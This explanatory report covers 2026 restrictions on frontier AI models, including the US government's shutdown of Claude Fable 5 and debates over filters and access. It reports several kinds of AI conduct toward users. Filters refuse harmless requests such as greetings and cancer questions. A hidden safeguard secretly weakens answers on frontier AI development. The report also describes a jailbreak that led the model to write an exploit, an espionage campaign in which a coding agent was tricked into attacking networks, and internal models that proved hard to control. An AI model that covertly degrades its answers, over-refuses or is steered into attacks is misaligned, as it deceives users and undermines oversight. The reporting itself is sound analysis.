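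Access outside the US narrowed and then widened during the year. In June, Mythos Preview went to organisations in more than 15 countries. By September, the US government had become involved in approving users, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign ones. The lowest tier now accepts national identity cards, which the US doesn't issue, so individuals abroad can presumably apply.

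### Models that stay inside the company

Vetting programmes can't give outsiders access to a model that its maker keeps to itself. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei explained that Anthropic had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson reports that the company had also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly.

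Fable 5.2 remains on sale, and Anthropic could still give a newer model to vetted users during a pause in general releases. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic decides when they have. Customers can't judge whether that decision is right because the company hasn't published the standard or shown how far short of it the classifiers fall.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely, because they had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

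OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but a model that is hard to control can still do damage while the company's own staff use it. Anthropic has since given what Amodei called "employee-like access" to METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and to the consulting firm Accenture.

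## What happened when the US government cut off access in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. The ban also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of vetted partners could use. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the ban 18 days later.

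### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, that took a voluntary approach to the security of advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Officials had spent weeks fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing of new models should be, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

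*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to help decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

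That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce's power over exports comes from a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. The department could therefore still issue a binding directive on 12 June, when agencies had barely started on the voluntary framework.

Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch. A person close to the company said officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald. If so, the approval evidently didn't bind the Commerce Department.

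### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. When the government learned of this, it first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

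The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

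It took longer than that. In a blog post, Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 the message "hi" about once a minute. At 9:59 pm the script got an error instead of a reply. The error message suggested using Opus 4.8, which stayed available along with Anthropic's other models.

The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting staff access could shut out people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

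### How using a model can count as an export

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the US system for dual-use items.

An export in this sense doesn't have to cross a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engine maker in Ohio shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to India. Releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents don't count. The rule makes sense for technical knowledge, because people can remember what they learn and take it home.

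The Commerce Department imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person.

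Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Fable's reported abilities give some factual basis for that concern. But a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence is a strange basis for cutting off ordinary users in Canada, and Mayer Brown calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

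It is also doubtful that answering a customer's question releases any technology. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Some answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That definition could cover a working exploit, but hardly a translated contract. Yet the letter required a licence for the models themselves, regardless of what they produced.

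The Bureau's own advisory opinions also count against the directive. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

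Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program.

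On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Lawyers who had read the letter were more sceptical. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which probably left a court little to decide.

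### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly defended the government's action. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only when the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

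Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its 30 June account, it said weaker models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It also said every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If this is right, the ban did not keep the reported results from anyone, because an attacker could have got them from a model that stayed on sale.

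Anthropic ran these tests itself and obviously wanted them to come out this way. Still, the tests included competitors' models, and the company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The tests don't show what else the same technique might have unlocked. Officials had reason to ask, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from it. Anthropic answered that the technique had got into the filter's safety margin but no further. It added that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the department's technical experts thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate on 12 June.

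The two sides were also already in conflict. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, so some people suspected retaliation. But later in June the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that the worry about cyber abilities was real, even if Anthropic was treated more harshly.

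Other agencies did not review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). House members had already written to the department on 18 June with questions about this new use of export law (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

### The return of the models

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first suggests that officials trusted users they knew more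 than they trusted filters.

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Mythos 5 was limited to US organisations at first, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

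Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter against the Amazon technique, at the price of more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic also announced several commitments to the government:

- Before it broadly releases a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to test both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside them.
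- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Separately, it has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

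Much of this extended existing practice. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so earlier testing alone would not have prevented the June dispute. Sharing information about jailbreaks faster might have prevented it, since Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

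Anthropic complained on 12 June that Commerce had followed no transparent process. It also warned that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. The company did not object to government control in principle. Days before the directive, Dario Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

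### OpenAI's delayed release

The government also held back GPT-5.6, though by request. Axios reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners. Its source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

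OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). (Sol was then the name of the company's flagship model, not its everyday one.) In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. The company agreed to the limited release because it expected this to be the fastest route to a general one. It objected to making such a process permanent, saying that this would keep the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks.

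Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the names of prospective customers and officials gave feedback. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. The White House denied that OpenAI needed one, and an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That matches the executive order, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's model after the competitor refused a request. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, which seems closer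 to what OpenAI experienced.

### The effect on customers and allies

Some of Anthropic's customers may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned about business software that automatically adopts the newest model. A sales platform built this way could have stopped working on Friday evening even though no one at the company had chosen Fable 5. Switching to Opus 4.8 restored service, but a bank or hospital might have had to validate the replacement first.

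If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American companies with foreign staff would have had to keep those employees away from every internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. The practical damage is harder to establish. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model, but any pilot of Fable 5 was at most three days old. The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more for security. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

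*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected immediate reactions from across Europe's political spectrum. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Several French politicians responded by calling for more investment in domestic AI, which some of them would have wanted anyway. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, also spoke of the dangers of relying too heavily on a few American providers, according to Techstrong IT.

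The ban overshadowed the discussion of AI when G7 leaders met in France that week. The European Commission accepted that powerful models might justify security measures but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. Bertuzzi (2026) adds in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. The ban embarrassed the Europeans who had argued for closer ties with the United States.

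Many of these critics described the episode as proof that the United States has a "kill switch" for European technology. The law professor Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the directive may have been justified or disproportionate but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The available evidence supports Christakis on intent, since the dispute began with a jailbreak and ended with a new filter. But the directive still affected allies, because Commerce made no exception for them on 12 June and restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations on 26 June.

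Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the government's action that countries without a frontier developer have access to the best models only as a privilege, which the country that makes them can withdraw within days. This matters for security because attackers have begun to use such models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If defenders come to need frontier models to keep up, dependence on a foreign supplier becomes a serious weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski think this danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from basic failings such as unpatched software.

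### Later use of the power

Commerce does not appear to have used export law to cut off access to another model between July and early December 2026. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so a narrower order could exist without outsiders knowing, but an order that took a widely used model offline would be hard to hide. The November rule on remote computing controls chips, not access to finished models.

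The government still influences access without a second directive, because it takes part in decisions about who gets the Mythos models. It also did not give up the legal theory behind the first directive when it lifted the ban. Mayer Brown suggested a more predictable alternative, in which Commerce would identify the technical characteristics of the models that concern it and publish a general control. Developers would then at least know the threshold before they released a model.

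## Who is dissatisfied, and about what?

People who object to the limits on frontier AI make five different complaints. Filters block harmless requests, companies have hidden some limits from the users they affect, many people can't get the best models at all, those who can may lose access overnight, and private companies make most of the decisions. A remedy for one complaint often does nothing for another. A more accurate filter would help a doctor whose question about cancer is sent to a weaker model, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't decide what doctors may ask.

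### Harmless requests that the filters block

Within a day of Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, users were posting harmless requests that had set off its filters. Claburn (2026) collected several of them in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's coding tool switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" and the tool had not yet opened any files. Another user couldn't get help with editing the CV of an application security architect. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter.

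The greeting alone is unlikely to explain Famulare's trouble, since the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Something attached to the account, such as stored instructions, may have triggered the filters, in which case rewording the greeting would not have helped.

Some of these faults did not last. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model on 10 June. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

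Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, objected on principle. In a post that Reece (2026) quoted, he called it "deeply wrong" to use filters that restricted harmless activities, such as research on language models, and were so sensitive that they often blocked medical questions too. He added that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including GPT-2.

Few people disputed that the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had predicted in its launch announcement that the safeguards would frustrate some users. The company thought an earlier release justified this, but most of the affected users disagreed.

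Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users for Anthropic. If 1% of them ran into a false alarm, that would be 180,000 to 300,000 people, enough to fill social media with complaints even if the other 99% had no problem. Only paying customers could use Fable 5, so the number affected was probably lower.

Anthropic's August update to the biology filter should have resolved most complaints like Unutmaz's. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filter still blocked dual-use work, so the update helped professional researchers much less.

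### Complaints about Gemini

Google's users made similar complaints that summer, but the evidence is weaker. The fullest account is *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), published by The AI Downside, an anonymous website that documents problems with AI. The article attributes the refusals to a Gemini app update that Google shipped around 26 August, whose release notes didn't mention filters.

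According to posts on Google's support forum, the app stopped partway through stories that mentioned blood or injury, and sometimes suggested a crisis helpline. When one person asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, the app treated the question as a possible "security risk". Developers complained that answers also vanished midway in Google AI Studio, a tool for testing the models, even when they set its adjustable filter to "Block none".

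One user ran 26 tests and concluded that the filters wrongly blocked harmless character descriptions while letting explicit images through. The AI Downside gives two dates for this user's report, 9 August and 9 September, but the second is a day after its own article appeared.

The article also says that the app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after the update, a figure it credits to the app-tracking company MWM. Even if the figure is right, the filters may not be the cause. MWM reported an almost identical drop of 0.79 stars after an update in June, which it attributed to faults in the app. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026), published on 6 August, found that heavy users complained mainly about basic errors and about the model losing track of short conversations. Some also said that Google had sharply tightened its safety systems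 and usage quotas, but that was nearly three weeks before the update blamed for the problem.

So some Gemini users clearly were annoyed by filters in August. Nobody has shown that the filters cost the app 0.8 stars.

### The limits that Anthropic hid

The angriest reaction to Fable 5 concerned a restriction that few customers would have encountered. Anthropic's launch announcement listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a filter sent their request to Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that the announcement left out a fourth category. That category appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

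This category was "frontier LLM development", which means building the most capable language models. Anthropic gave three examples: the software that prepares and feeds in data for pre-training, the systems that spread a training run over many chips, and the design of AI chips. If Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer it, but less well than it could, and the user would not know. The original passage, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, named three ways to weaken the answers:

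- Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which can make a model worse at one subject while leaving it nearly unchanged elsewhere.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent as much traffic as the average customer and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, the safeguards would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. If they sent ten times as much, the share would have been about 3%.

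Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that technical enforcement was necessary because the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break the terms.

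Secrecy mattered because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a university researcher asks why a training run slows down when it is spread over 64 chips. The researcher would lose only a minute to an open refusal, but might spend a week following bad advice from a weakened answer, or wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. Anthropic said it was targeting only frontier development, but the researcher would have had no way to find out whether the safeguards had made that distinction correctly.

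### What the researchers objected to

Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* that the developer Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage. The protests began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed models and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

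Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called the policy "appalling" and said that it made Anthropic look "anti-science". Lambert's Interconnects essay is more measured than those posts. In it, he accepts that the cybersecurity and biology filters are frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, because the company tells users about them. He objects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI", meaning that it works against the person it is supposed to serve. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

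Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the secret degradation "shockingly hostile". He also worried that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". On this view, the damage went well beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected, because people who felt deceived about one safeguard would be less likely to believe the reasons for the others.

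In an interview for *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Zeff, 2026), Will Brown, research lead at the start-up Prime Intellect, raised two practical problems. Developers who got no notice could not tell whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, and companies that test models for safety and reliability might unknowingly have measured a weakened one. The second problem is particularly awkward for Anthropic because it relies on outside testers to confirm its claims about safety. Brown also said Anthropic seemed to be starting to "pull the ladder up behind them".

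Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, cared less about secrecy than about who was still allowed to do frontier research. He argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model to build better ones while hampering others who tried, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his alternative, in which the company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard said that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, though a competitor could use the top model to build something better. The proposal would at least stop a leader from using its own model to extend its lead, whereas Anthropic's policy helped the leader do so.

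"Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," wrote Behnam Neyshabur, imitating the restricted model. Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist before leaving the company, argued that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress and does more harm than good. The restrictions, as Anthropic worded them, did not cover ordinary AI work on cancer, but while the safeguards were invisible, no cancer researcher could have confirmed that such work was unaffected.

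Not everyone joined in the criticism. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote mainly about how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models rather than about the restrictions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considered the secrecy a serious mistake but the restriction itself legitimate, whether Anthropic's motive for refusing to help others build frontier models is safety, competition or both.

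### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. On 11 June the company published a revised system card that lists the new policy among its changes.

| | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability | Opus 4.8 answers in Anthropic's apps; by default, the API refuses |
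| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |
| Anthropic's estimate of the reach | About 0.03% of traffic | None in the revised system card |
| False positives, according to Anthropic | Very few | More, at least at first |

Anthropic's developer account also explained why the company had hidden the limits, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so the company needs time to make them robust, and that hidden safeguards could be narrower and ready sooner. This is plausible as engineering, because users who see that a request was blocked can rephrase it until it goes through, and hiding the limits keeps them from knowing there is anything to get round. But honest users also can't report a mistake if they don't know that a limit was applied.

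Anthropic also cited national security. It told Fortune that the United States and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for example by optimising their own chips. This argument justifies the restriction on chip design better than it justifies giving an American academic weaker help with a training run.

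The change satisfied only some critics. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick correction and said it dealt with a key concern but did not fully repair the broken trust. Some of the distrust was older, as developers had complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool and made it worse. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

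OpenAI had faced a milder form of the same complaint in September 2025, when it began to move ChatGPT conversations about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model partway through. Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. Unlike Anthropic, which wanted certain users to get worse answers, OpenAI wanted to give people in distress more careful ones.

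### Being shut out, or losing access suddenly

Other people object that they can't use the best models at all, or can't use them on terms they accept. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes the broadest version of this complaint in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if they join one of a few secretive companies. He says universities are "essentially unable to access" state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. That is fair for a university that wants to train such a model, examine its weights or study it without filters, but it overstates the problem for one that only wants to use Fable 5, which it can buy.

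Large, wealthy companies can be dissatisfied too. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* relays a report in The Verge that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day record, which Anthropic could keep for up to two years if its systems flagged a violation of its rules. Microsoft used all other Claude models under agreements that left no stored record, so its objection was to the record rather than to what Fable 5 would answer.

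The complaint about sudden loss comes mainly from the June shutdown, which drew protests from European politicians and a lawsuit from one customer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* was more practical, looking forward to the model's return or to other providers offering something as capable.

Customers can also lose a feature while the model stays online. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was working on a platform for victims of sexual violence when an update to Gemini 2.5 apparently disabled the settings that loosened its filters. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, this made apps for trauma survivors unusable. The survivors had not chosen Gemini and may not have known that the apps relied on it.

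*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the same difficulty for people who evaluate models. Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so a score that includes their effect may not stay accurate. For example, a hospital that tested Fable 5 in July and deployed it in September would have been using a model with the same name but different limits.

### Objections to companies deciding at all

Konwinski mainly objects to who set the limits, and would still object if every filter worked perfectly. Of the hidden limits, Konwinski writes, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and describes many leaders of the frontier companies as thoughtful people. But "good intentions are not a governance system", and Konwinski argues that a company that controls access to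 an important technology starts to act as its unelected governor.

*Behold Mythos!*, in The Batch, objected on commercial grounds to Anthropic's limits on building competing AI. It compared them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows for software that competes with its own. It held that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose, and that disclosing the restriction does not make it acceptable. The comparison isn't exact, because Fable 5 might do much of the work of building the competing product, and Windows does not. The article did accept restrictions on who may use a dangerous ability, and called it reasonable to keep the unfiltered model for selected partners while security teams prepared.

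Devon, who founded Abliteration.ai and asked Claburn to withhold his surname, predicted that people would not accept "companies that centralize control over their lives" in the long term. His business helps people remove safeguards from models, so he gains from such dissatisfaction. But even he said there were legitimate concerns about how people use frontier models.

People who reject company control disagree about what should replace it. Lambert expected that governments would eventually want AI either under their own control or open to everyone, and considered an open ecosystem far safer. Three days after Lambert's essay, the Commerce Department exercised government control. Critics who had complained that Anthropic decided too much then had to consider whether they preferred to have officials decide.

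### How common is the dissatisfaction?

Nearly all of these complaints come from social media, bug trackers, newsletters and interviews. They show that some people had specific problems, but not how many others share their views. People whose requests go through seldom post about it, while a programmer who uses Fable 5 all day is more likely to trigger a filter and has more reason to complain.

The volume of protest is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. The blogger Robert Scoble said he had "never seen the AI community so angry" about a major release, and much of that anger concerned a restriction on 0.03% of traffic. The biology filter blocked most requests in its field, yet no comparable protest forced Anthropic to change it within a day. AI researchers are unusually well placed to spot a problem in a system card and publicize it, while a hospital laboratory with the same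 grievance might only file a bug report.

Surveys of the general public give a very different impression from the posts of heavy users. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both main parties chose "too fast".

The two kinds of evidence don't contradict each other, because the poll measured opinions about the speed of AI development, while complaints about filters concern particular answers. A nurse might think that AI is developing much too quickly and still be annoyed when a model won't explain a lab result. If 5% of adults had run into a filter and wanted it loosened, all of them could belong to the 64% who answered "too fast" or to the 36% who didn't, and the poll results would be the same.

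Fable 5's filters also affect people differently. Someone who never uses it benefits when the filters prevent a cyberattack and loses nothing when they block a harmless request. A vaccine researcher gets the same protection but has harmless requests blocked several times a day. Even if both understood the risks equally well, they could reasonably want different filters.

Not all critics of restricted access want faster AI. Howard presented his proposal as a way to slow AI that improves itself. Konwinski wants more independent researchers at the frontier, partly because they would find dangers that companies miss. Anthropic itself argued in an essay that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* noted that Anthropic would not pause alone, for fear that the "least cautious"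 developers would catch up. Someone who answered "too fast" in October could agree with Howard that a company does not slow anything down by holding others back while it continues its own work.

This suggests that the two groups may share a distrust of company control, but AP-NORC's question can't confirm it, because wanting slower development doesn't show whom a person would trust to slow it. Some of the 64% may be glad that Anthropic filters its models strictly. Others may object to Anthropic as strongly as Konwinski does, but for building such models at all. To tell these people apart, pollsters would have to ask who should decide what a powerful model may do, and offer the companies, the government and the users as possible answers.

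## Do the restrictions protect the public or the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they limit access to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. Critics reply that the same limits hold back competitors. Both may be right, since a rule can prevent harm and also make money for the company that wrote it. The companies' motives still matter because outsiders can't check most of these decisions and have to judge how far to trust future ones.

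### How much does access help attackers?

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a system that passed tasks to Anthropic's coding agent, and tricked the agent into treating them as defensive security tests. The agent scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in for only a few decisions. The group broke into a small number of its roughly thirty targets.

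So attackers can use a commercial model to do most of the work of a break-in. It is less clear how much the model added, because nobody knows what the group would have achieved without it. The group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so people had to check its work.

Tests on simulated networks give better data. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported results from a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. The best public models had made almost no progress in it eighteen months earlier. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps, more than half of the attack. Each attempt cost about £65, and no public model completed the whole attack.

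By July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, were completing up to seven in ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. AISI estimates that each attempt costs $85 with two of Anthropic's models. At that price and a 70% success rate, each completed attack would cost about $121.

Neither test compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't, and AISI's network had no defenders. The NCSC found the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI does not yet get attackers into networks with sound basic security. That may change, because Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Patching doesn't help against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

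Anthropic's evidence for Fable 5's biology filter is less direct, because it comes from a prediction test on a harmless virus. Making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so the score doesn't show how much the model would help someone make one. The argument for restricting the use of models in biology therefore depends more on how bad the harm could be than on proof that the models make it likely.

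### The argument for starting strict

A company can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did in August, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it spreads. When the size of a danger is unknown, this difference is a reason to start with a strict limit and relax it later.

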